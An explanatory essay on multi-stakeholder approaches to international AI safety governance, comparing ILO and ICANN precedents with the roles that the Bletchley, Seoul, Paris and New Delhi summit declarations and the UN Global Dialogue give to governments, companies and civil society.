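# Multi-stakeholder approaches to international governance of AI safety

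## What multi-stakeholder governance means and where it came from

In multi-stakeholder governance, governments and non-state groups both have a recognised role in making, applying or checking rules. The non-state groups usually include companies, academics and civil society organisations, which are non-profits that represent a cause or a group of people and are independent of governments and companies. They often also include the technical community, made up of engineers, researchers and standards bodies who take part for their expertise. Each of these categories is called a stakeholder group. The idea has a long history in labour law and a shorter, more contentious one in internet governance. In recent years governments, scientists and companies have applied it to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

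The older alternative is multilateral governance, in which governments may consult others but only governments decide. *Multistakeholderism* (Scholte, 2020) reviews more than 300 works on the subject and separates two forms. In the "ancillary" form, an intergovernmental body such as the World Health Organization brings companies or charities into its work but stays in charge. In the "executive" form, the mixed body writes and runs the rules and answers to no intergovernmental organisation. The Forest Stewardship Council, which makes rules for sustainable logging, works this way. Scholte counts both forms as multi-stakeholder, along with some bodies that have no government members. Under the stricter definition above, much of the ancillary form is multilateral governance with outside participants.

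Two other arrangements are often mislabeled as multi-stakeholder governance. In a public consultation, an authority invites comments and then decides alone. In industry self-regulation, companies write rules for themselves and judge their own compliance. A company that hires outside experts to test its products is still regulating itself if it can end the contract and ignore the results.

In *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, Taggart and Abraham describe the norm behind multi-stakeholder governance, which is that everyone who affects a global problem or is affected by it should have a part in dealing with it. For a forest or a fishery, this gives a long but limited list of participants, but for advanced AI it includes nearly everyone. The norm also doesn't specify how much say each of them should have.

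### Three questions and four grades of power

Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, argued that "multi-stakeholder" is too crude as a yes-or-no label, and that organisers have applied it to processes that are not very open. Asking three questions about any forum or document is more useful.

The first is who can take part. This depends on who chooses the delegates and who can afford to attend, as well as on the formal admission rules.

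Once admitted, participants may have any of four kinds of power. They may *inform*, which means supplying facts or opinions that nobody has to act on. They may *advise*, in which case decision-makers must at least consider their recommendations. They may *decide*, by voting on a rule or giving consent that it needs to pass. Or they may *check* afterward, by inspecting, complaining, or removing officials. A group with no vote on a rule may still have a strong power to check how others apply it, so the four kinds are not a ranking.

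Finally, participants differ in whom they answer to. A union delegate who ignores the members can lose the post, while a company's representative answers to the company. An expert who takes part in a personal capacity answers to nobody in particular, which protects the expert's independence but also means that no one can recall an expert who does the job badly.

### A vote beside governments

The strongest precedent is the International Labour Organization (ILO), now a UN agency. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), each member state sends four delegates to a yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own country's government.

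An ILO convention, or treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. If every delegation is complete and everyone votes, governments hold half the votes, and employers and workers hold a quarter each. Governments therefore cannot pass a convention alone. Employers and workers can block one by voting together, but they cannot pass one, and neither group can block one by itself. Technical experts may join the conference's committees, but without a vote.

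The founders evidently worried that governments would fill the employers' and workers' seats with their own supporters. A government nominates all four delegates, but it must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, where such organisations exist. If it names only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote. The conference can reject an improperly chosen delegate by a two-thirds vote. IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), a union federation's account, describes questions in the credentials committee about the legitimacy of the official delegation from Belarus.

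Employers and workers help monitor compliance as well as make decisions. An employers' or workers' association may file a claim that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. The ILO's Governing Body can then ask the government to reply, and can publish the claim if the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes. A single conference delegate can also file a complaint that can lead to a formal inquiry. However, employers and workers cannot bind a state against its will, because a convention binds only the members that ratify it.

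The procedure still produces rules, including rules about software. On 12 June 2026 the conference voted 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, to adopt a convention on platform work, such as driving or delivery jobs that workers get through an app. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. The ILO is an awkward model for AI safety, though, because it needs organised constituencies that can name a delegate and hold that delegate accountable. Unions and employers' federations can do this, but people who may suffer harm from an AI system mostly have no such organisation.

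### "In their respective roles"

By contrast, engineers and companies ran most of the internet's technical systems before many governments took much interest. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. It worked under a contract with the United States government, and by the early 2000s other governments resented this.

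The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, took up the dispute. In the Tunis Agenda, the governments at the summit defined internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, rules and procedures "by governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles".

Those last four words matter most because the next paragraph of the Agenda gives each group a different role. Governments declared that policy authority over public issues is "the sovereign right of States". They gave companies an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society one "especially at community level". They thanked academics and engineers for their contribution within the other groups. Advocates of an equal partnership can therefore quote the definition, while those who want governments in charge can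 quote the paragraph after it. Governments did accept some limits, agreeing to make public policy in consultation with the other groups and to keep out of day-to-day technical operations.

They also asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the Internet Governance Forum, an open meeting for every stakeholder group. The forum may discuss issues, publish and, "where appropriate", make recommendations. The summit gave it "no oversight function" and made its process non-binding. On the scale above, its participants inform and occasionally advise. That weakness probably explains some of its openness, since governments have less reason to restrict who attends a meeting that makes no decisions.

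ICANN is more unusual because governments serve as advisers, through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The committee's *Operating Principles* (2025) require ICANN to ensure that this advice is "duly taken into account", but governments have no veto. In 2011, ICANN's board approved .XXX, a domain for pornography, against the committee's advice. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* points out, however, that government pressure can work as a veto even when governments have no legal power to block a decision.

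When the American contract ended in 2016, the power to check ICANN passed to the "Empowered Community", which has five members: the governments' committee, a committee for individual internet users, and three organisations for those who deal with network addresses, country domains and generic domains. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, in *GAC's Involvement in the Empowered Community Administration (ECA)*, counts nine powers, including the power to reject ICANN's budgets and strategic plans. The community can remove the whole board. Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab* describes the community's only real functions since 2016 as approving board appointments and rubber-stamping the budget.

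Still, its consent matters to some extent. In July 2026 the Empowered Community Administration (2026) certified changes to ICANN's most protected bylaws and named four members that had approved them, not including the governments' committee.

Accountability at ICANN is less clear. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* explains that directors owe their duties to ICANN, not to the group that nominated them. A group therefore cannot instruct the director it nominated, and ordinary internet users cannot vote anyone out.

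### The review of December 2025

Twenty years after Tunis, the UN reviewed the whole settlement. CircleID's *WSIS+20* gives the best account of the talks. From June 2025 the two ambassadors in charge, from Albania and Kenya, held open consultations on successive drafts. Few governments attended, but one draft drew more than 100 written comments from all the stakeholder groups. The final negotiations began at UN headquarters on 9 December, and the organisers shut out non-state participants. The ambassadors had backed an informal "sounding board" to link the consultations to the negotiations, but its members could not attend even as silent observers.

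The old dispute over the role of governments returned within the Internet Governance Forum. Some governments wanted a separate governmental track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations, which supporters of the forum thought would end its multi-stakeholder character. There was a serious argument for the demand. Open meetings favour those who can afford to travel to them, while a governmental body at least gives each country one seat. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports a worry among the G77, a bloc of developing countries, that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect everyone else.

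The talks nearly failed. Governments challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs in one late draft, and the United States said it could not support the document. A group of leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department defending the forum and the multi-stakeholder approach. The United States eventually let the text through, with reservations. It is unclear whether the letter made the difference, but the organisations behind it could reach a negotiator from outside the closed negotiations, and most civil society organisations have no comparable access.

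The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted by consensus on 17 December, kept the Tunis definition, including the phrase "respective roles", and made the forum a permanent UN body. Member states compromised on the governmental track by asking the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". They also welcomed a new UN dialogue on AI governance, with similar wording about who should take part.

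Readers have interpreted the resolution in opposite ways. The Internet Society titled its account *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, while the English summary by the RCC, a regional communications body, says the resolution consolidates a "multilateral approach". CircleID sees progress in the resolution's 51 references to stakeholders and the multi-stakeholder approach, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda. The count is weak evidence of progress because stakeholders could not watch governments agree on the wording.

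### Why AI safety raises the question

The case for sharing power over AI starts from two facts reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). First, a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems, but people almost anywhere can access many of them, so one country's rules cannot contain the risk. Second, private companies build most of the advanced models and share too little information about them. A government that wants to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore needs knowledge held largely by the firms it would regulate. This is a reason to include the companies in governance, but also a reason to fear capture, in which a governing body comes to serve those it is meant to oversee. Outside scientists and civil society organisations can test what companies tell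 governments, but only if they get access too.

### The documents and whom they bind

The Carnegie Endowment expected early progress on AI to come through non-binding texts, because treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. Much of the debate about who should govern AI safety has taken place in documents with little or no legal force. These documents differ in who issues them and what the issuers commit to.

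| Document | Who speaks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | The governments that endorse it at an AI summit | Nobody in law; those governments make a political promise |
| Consensus statement | The signatories, usually scientists, for themselves | Nobody |
| Scientific assessment | Expert authors, who review the evidence for policymakers | Nobody; policy choices stay with others |
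| Company commitment | The company | The company, by its own word, unless a law or contract adds force |
| Open letter | Anyone who signs | Nobody, including those to whom the signatories address it |

Consensus statements and open letters are easy to confuse because both end in a list of names. The signatories of a consensus statement have agreed on its wording, often after meeting to debate it. An open letter may collect thousands of signatures from people who did not help draft it, so a long list of signatures is better evidence of how widely people share a concern than of exactly what they agree on.

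A nonbinding agreement can still lead to action. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, 28 countries agreed to commission a scientific assessment from independent experts. Governments can also be involved in company commitments. A few months earlier, seven AI companies had agreed with the Biden administration on voluntary safeguards, including security testing. The White House helped settle the terms, but no law required the companies to keep their promises.

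## The roles that AI summit declarations give to governments, companies and others

Governments met at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026 and endorsed a declaration at each. All four declarations include some version of the idea that governments, companies, scientists and civil society should work together, but they differ greatly in how much they assign to anyone. They have no legal force, so a duty in them is only a task that the signatories gave to a particular party. The verbs are the best guide to whether they did so. Outsiders can later check whether a named group did what a declaration says it "will" do or has a "responsibility" to do, but there is little to check when governments merely "encourage" or "take note of" something.

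| Summit | Endorsers | Firmest wording on developers | Part for scientists and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | To "work together" with governments and companies |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | A "particular responsibility" | To join "conversations around AI governance" |
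| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | A "particular responsibility" for safety | To help identify thresholds of severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | To join "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None beyond "industry-led voluntary measures" | "Multistakeholder engagement"; a platform for scientists |

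### Bletchley Park

Britain convened the first summit to discuss two dangers from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), whose endorsers included the United States and China, states that "all actors have a role to play in ensuring the safety of AI". It lists nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia, but does not specify what each role is. The list omits the public, whom the declaration mentions elsewhere as the people whose trust governments want and whom the science should benefit.

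The signatories are more definite about the developers of frontier AI, who they say have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. They only "encourage all relevant actors" to be suitably transparent about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. A developer that published nothing would not have broken any undertaking, and no company endorsed the declaration anyway.

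Governments set themselves an agenda of "building respective risk-based policies", while recognising that national approaches may differ. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and at the summit they also backed the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. They gave civil society no task of its own.

### The agreement on safety testing

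A more specific agreement came on the second day. According to the UK government's (2023) programme, the prime minister would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" for that session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists the parties to the agreement. The governmental parties were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

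Eighteen of the 28 countries that had endorsed the declaration a day earlier were not parties to the testing agreement in their own right, among them China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Rappler reported that a Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, signed the declaration on the Wednesday, but that China was absent on the Thursday and did not join the agreement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described the participating governments as "like-minded". It is unclear whether Britain left China out or China stayed away.

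Civil society groups were not part of the agreement, though the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that their representatives met the leaders and companies that day. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that three representatives took part, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Kak praised the testing plans but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

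The governments accepted responsibility for "the overall framework for AI in their countries". They also recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models, before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and, if this was safe, to share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model. Britain went furthest by launching an AI Safety Institute, which was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models.

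Companies commit to less. Developers have a responsibility "to devise and conduct safety testing", to be transparent and to find technical means of reducing risk. Read strictly, this is a responsibility to test their own products, which most of them already did. They also agreed that collaborating with governments on testing was important, but the statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model or to delay a release because of what a government found.

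British officials described the deal in stronger terms elsewhere. The chair's summary says that the companies "agreed that they would support" independent evaluation of their next models, meaning tests by people the developer does not control, and it refers to "state-led testing" before release. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak announced "a historic agreement" to test models before and after release, and said that governments should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was less enthusiastic in the same release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

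Reporters noticed the lack of precise terms at the time. Axios could not tell which models governments would test, or when, and *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that "details were light" on early access for governments. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter, citing a Politico investigation, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the British institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The newsletter's report is second-hand and could easily have missed confidential tests. But because nobody had published precise terms, outsiders could not establish whether a company had broken its word.

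### Seoul

The leaders' text at Seoul came from the same ten countries and the EU as the testing statement, and ministers from a larger group endorsed a second text the next day. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China is on the participants' list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) but endorsed neither text. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, are also missing from the ministers' list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand.

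The leaders affirmed "active multi-stakeholder collaboration" and promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations around AI governance". This promise guarantees stakeholders only a chance to inform those conversations.

Ministers wrote more about their own work, recognising a role in setting frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in their own countries and an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations". Six months earlier, the smaller group had spoken of "seeing that" such evaluations take place. Promoting evaluations is a weaker commitment than seeing that they happen, but more than twice as many countries accepted it.

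The ministers' text also contains the most substantial role that any of the four summits offered to outsiders. Governments planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without adequate safeguards. The ministers' examples included a model that could meaningfully help somebody make a biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The plan would have involved civil society organisations in deciding what counts as too dangerous, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

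Companies at Seoul made separate safety commitments, which the leaders only "note" in their declaration. In July 2026, reviewers working with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

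### Paris and the two refusals

France and India, the co-chairs of the Paris summit, gave outsiders a larger part in the preparations. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months. Its job was to find points of consensus and map the needs of AI governance, so its members could inform and perhaps advise the governments.

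Companies and other non-state bodies may have signed the main declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, but the published lists of signatories differ. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the French president's office, lists several non-state signatories, including BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes only states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French list may have been published in a hurry, since it counts Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. If it is right about the non-state signatories, Paris is the only one of the four summits at which a company or consumer group endorsed the main declaration alongside governments.

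The statement they endorsed gave them little to do. It sets no duties for developers and does not mention frontier AI. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and takes note of "the voluntary commitments launched there", but the only risks it specifically promises to keep addressing are those "to information integrity". It also recognises "the need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues". A footnote in the French version ties that phrase to the World Summit on the Information Society, whose division of "respective roles" left public policy to governments.

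The United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the statement. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British government spokesperson, who said that the government agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied following Washington's lead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal, but its own complaint was about the tension between environmental promises and the industry's need for energy.

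The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no official reason for not signing the Paris declaration. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance's speech is better evidence of the government's general attitude than of its specific objection. Fortune (2025) reported that Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", and that he told delegates too much regulation could kill the industry.

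The British government said that the statement was too vague about security, while the American government apparently thought it supported international governance too strongly. Changing the text to satisfy Britain might well have made the American objection stronger.

### New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration has the most endorsers and sets the fewest tasks. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other published counts range from 86 to 91. The only date on the official list is that of the summit, 19 February 2026, so it may include governments that joined later. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

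The declaration has little substance, as was likely for a text that all of these governments had to accept. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "risk" or "civil society". In the section on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers "recognize the importance of" security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. They also take note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guiding principles, without binding themselves to any of them. They "remain committed" to their "shared aspirations", but this wording creates no duty.

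Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text is puzzling. Britain objected that the Paris text was vague about governance and weak on national security, but this applies at least as well to the New Delhi text, so the objection is harder to accept as the full explanation for its refusal in 2025. The American endorsement is easier to understand, because the New Delhi text doesn't refer to inclusivity, diversity or multilateralism, and does refer to "respecting national sovereignty". It is not known whether the drafters chose this wording to bring the United States back.

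### What "inclusive" came to mean

From the first summit, at Bletchley, governments used "inclusive" in two senses. When they called for an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", they meant hearing from experts in many countries about extreme risks. When they wrote of "inclusive AI and bridging the digital divide", they meant that poorer countries should be able to use the technology. The first sense mattered more at a summit about catastrophic risks, and it shaped the plans for the scientific assessment, whose advisory panel had representatives from the participating countries.

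The Seoul summit made "inclusivity" one of three official priorities, alongside safety and innovation. Nearly everything that ministers wrote under that heading concerned equitable benefits, education and capacity-building, which is help with the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Only one sentence encouraged developing countries to take part in "joint efforts and discussions". The Paris declaration included the word in its title and put accessibility "to reduce digital divides" first among its priorities. The New Delhi declaration dropped the word, but sharing AI's benefits became its main theme. Its opening principle is that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

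The change came about partly because India and France, as hosts, wanted different things from a summit than Britain had. It also came about because most of the governments that joined at Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate, and many of their citizens have poor access to AI. At Paris, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in a speech published by the United Nations.

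People who worry about extreme risks saw the shift as a failure. After Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft of the Paris statement, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI complained that it had "absolutely nothing about the global security risks posed by superintelligent AI systems". In the subtitle of *The Paris Summit*, the European Policy Centre asks whether the meeting was goodbye to global AI safety. An article on eTrade for all argues instead that Paris usefully ended Bletchley's preoccupation with risk and turned attention to innovation and the public good.

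For the question of who governs, the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing decisions matters more than the conflict both sides tend to see between shared benefits and safety. A country can receive cheap computing power, train thousands of engineers and still have no say in whether a company in California releases a dangerous model. A reasonable reply is that a country without engineers could not use a say if it had one, because its officials could not test a model or judge what a company told them about it. Some of what governments welcomed at New Delhi would help with this, such as training for public officials and a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. These measures would prepare countries to take part in decisions, but the declaration does not mention any decision-making process they could join.

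### Should the guest list be short?

Before it had sent out all the invitations, the UK government defended its plan for a small AI Safety Summit. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called for "a small and focused discussion" among about 100 people. The government accepted that AI also raised problems of bias, misinformation and job losses, but thought existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, also cited the small venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people attended.

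Speed is the best-supported part of the case. British ministers opened formal talks with other governments in early September 2023. Two months later they had a declaration endorsed by the United States and China, a plan for a scientific assessment and the outline of an agreement on testing. A UN conference would have struggled to agree on its agenda in that time. Sunak also argued that any effort on AI safety had to include the leading players, and he invited China over the objections of members of the governing party. By that standard, a summit mainly needs the governments and companies that can change how frontier AI develops, and a country or charity without its own model adds little.

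Company executives and ministers may also admit more in a closed session, and the chair's summary offers some support for this. It lists "more ambitious policies" that participants raised but did not adopt, including putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing and presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. However, the summary does not identify who supported or opposed these ideas. Rappler had to rely on two anonymous sources to report that Elon Musk told the gathering that governments should not rush into AI laws. Citizens lacked the information to hold their own minister to account for what was said in those sessions.

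Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations protested in an open letter that it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. In the version published by UNI Global Union, an international union federation, the signatories also called the summit a "closed-door event", too concerned with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Axios found that executives of medium-sized technology firms were frustrated too, because Britain had reserved company invitations for those with the largest models.

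That last complaint does not quite fit the published guest list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 40 entries for industry and related bodies, including start-ups and trade associations, and 46 for academia and civil society. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 of the industry entries as American. Stephanie Hare therefore overstated the case when she wrote that civil society was "noticeably absent" in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. But she was right about the kind of organisation that was missing, because most of the 46 are universities, learned societies and policy institutes. A few are groups that campaign about present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and none is a trade union.

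Britain answered that it had listened to others beforehand. It held a roundtable for civil society groups, partnered with the Royal Society and three other bodies on preparatory events, and let the public question officials on social media. The UK government later wrote that, since places were limited, it had welcomed insight from anyone with "the expertise and desire to contribute". Hare replied that such events could not replace having the expertise of unions, rights groups and children's organisations in the room. People at a preparatory workshop can inform those who decide, but then depend on them to remember what they heard, as do members of the citizens' panel that an outside group ran alongside the summit.

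It was reasonable to give governments and developers the main roles in the testing agreement because they could carry it out, whereas a union has no model to submit for testing. This is a better defence of the short list, but it does not justify leaving everyone else without a way to check the result. A union or consumer group could have had the right to see which models the institute had tested, when, and whether the company had waited for the findings. This would have done little to reduce speed or candour, and it would have settled most of the argument that followed in 2024.

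Four summits are poor evidence for another argument available to defenders of small meetings, that the declarations became weaker as the lists of endorsers grew. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, the hosts had different aims, and even the small Bletchley group produced a testing statement that nobody could enforce. It is also doubtful that more people write the declaration when a summit is bigger. EU governments finished approving the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The draft in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the New Delhi declaration, matches the final version almost word for word, so an invitation to the summit came too late for anyone who hoped to influence the text.

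## Who gets a seat in talks between governments

The UN and other intergovernmental bodies have more formal rules about outsiders than the AI summits do, but they too can admit people without giving them any influence.

An outsider may get three things from such a body. A *seat* is the right to be in the room, hear the discussion and see the documents. A *speaking slot* is a turn to address the meeting, which somebody else grants and can usually refuse. A *share in the decision* means that the participant's vote or consent counts towards the outcome. An outsider can have one without the others, like a witness who speaks and then has to leave, or an observer who attends every session but may not speak. Workers' delegates at the International Labour Organization have all three. In the UN's 2025 review of internet governance, non-state groups could comment on drafts for months, but they lost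 even their seats when the final negotiations began.

A speaking slot lets someone inform the decision-makers, or at best advise them. Observers who cannot speak still have a modest power to check governments, because they can tell the public which government asked for which change.

### The mandate of the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, governments agreed the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation. In it, they committed to set up a scientific panel on AI and to start a UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also called for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" with "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders", but did not settle what would count as meaningful.

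Spain and Costa Rica then led the talks on how the two bodies would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution defines the Dialogue as a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Dialogue covers seven subjects, from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source software, and excludes military AI. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, co-chair each meeting, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

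Under these rules, the first meeting had no decision to make. In 2027, however, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. They must take account of "contributions from other stakeholders", so other groups can advise, but only governments take part in the agreement. Egriselda López of El Salvador, a co-chair of the first Dialogue, said at the press conference in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that member states will decide on the common understandings.

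During the negotiations, governments considered giving themselves a bigger task. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the third draft provided for consultations on a General Assembly resolution about AI governance. The fourth draft, published in July 2025, dropped this provision. The final text uses the vaguer phrase "common understandings" and leaves their form open, so the decision governments have reserved for themselves may be quite small.

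### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists 163 national delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere. Estimates of attendance range from over 3,000 to over 4,200 people, perhaps because some count registrations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN convened all 193 member states, but that is the number invited, and 30 evidently did not send a delegation. Participation was still far wider than at any of the early AI summits.

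Seats were plentiful for those who could reach Geneva, but speaking slots were scarcer. On the first day, the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside two hours of plenary statements for governments and then one hour for a multi-stakeholder segment. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gave governments another 90 minutes on the second day, followed by 90 minutes that they shared with everyone else. Non-state speakers could have had at most two and a half of these six hours, and only if no minister spoke in the shared session.

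The shared session was substantive. It included *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, which Chima (2026) gave for the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital rights groups. On a panel earlier that day, another speaker reminded delegates that they were "not starting from scratch". The speaker thought AI governance should borrow from internet governance, which had more than 20 years of experience in running open processes.

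Governments and others came closest to parity in the four thematic discussions. In a letter of 8 June, the co-chairs named two leaders for each theme, one a government minister and the other from outside government (United Nations, 2026). For safe, secure and trustworthy AI, they chose Costa Rica's technology minister and the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found. The other outside leaders came from a chatbot company, a foundation that trains diplomats and an African legal technology group. Their job was to open the sessions, help settle the programme and help capture "key insights" for the co-chairs.

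This gave a few outsiders real influence over what people discussed. But the two ambassadors had chosen them from almost 200 people and organisations, taking expertise, region and gender into account. No group of companies or charities had elected them or could recall them. The same was true of the ordinary speakers, who applied through an online form, while member states used the UN's own system for delegations.

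### What 1,500 submissions can show

Before the meeting, the UN spent six months collecting views through regional, thematic and online consultations. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also published an open call for written submissions from governments, civil society, academics and technical experts (CADE, *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*). The UN received more than 1,500 submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

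The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, announced that governments were the only stakeholder group to place capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Prompted by this result, Tanner and colleagues asked policy experts at a meeting how global bodies should rank the two aims.

The form itself gives less reason to see a conflict. A copy completed by CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, lists seven themes and asks respondents to "select up to 4 priorities". It did not ask them to rank these, so the theme that came "first" was presumably the one that most members of a group had ticked. A government could tick both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. The ranking measures how common a priority was within each group, not how strongly anyone felt about it or what they would give up for it.

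The safety box was also very broad, so a company that wants common technical standards and a campaigner who wants binding law can both choose it. CCIA ticked "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and left the boxes for human rights and for transparency and oversight empty, though it suggested discussing all three under the heading of AI safety. The Global Digital Justice Forum (2026), a civil society coalition, also chose the safety theme, citing evidence of growing harm and the current reliance on voluntary measures.

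The UN also did not draw a sample. The respondents were people who had heard about the call and had time to answer, and a submission from a large country presumably counted as much as one from a small charity. The results therefore reflect the views of the organisations that took part, not those of the public. The same problem affects another finding the organisers liked, reported by IT-Online, that more than 500 submissions included support for continuing the process. That is about a third of the total, and all the submissions came from people who had already chosen to contribute.

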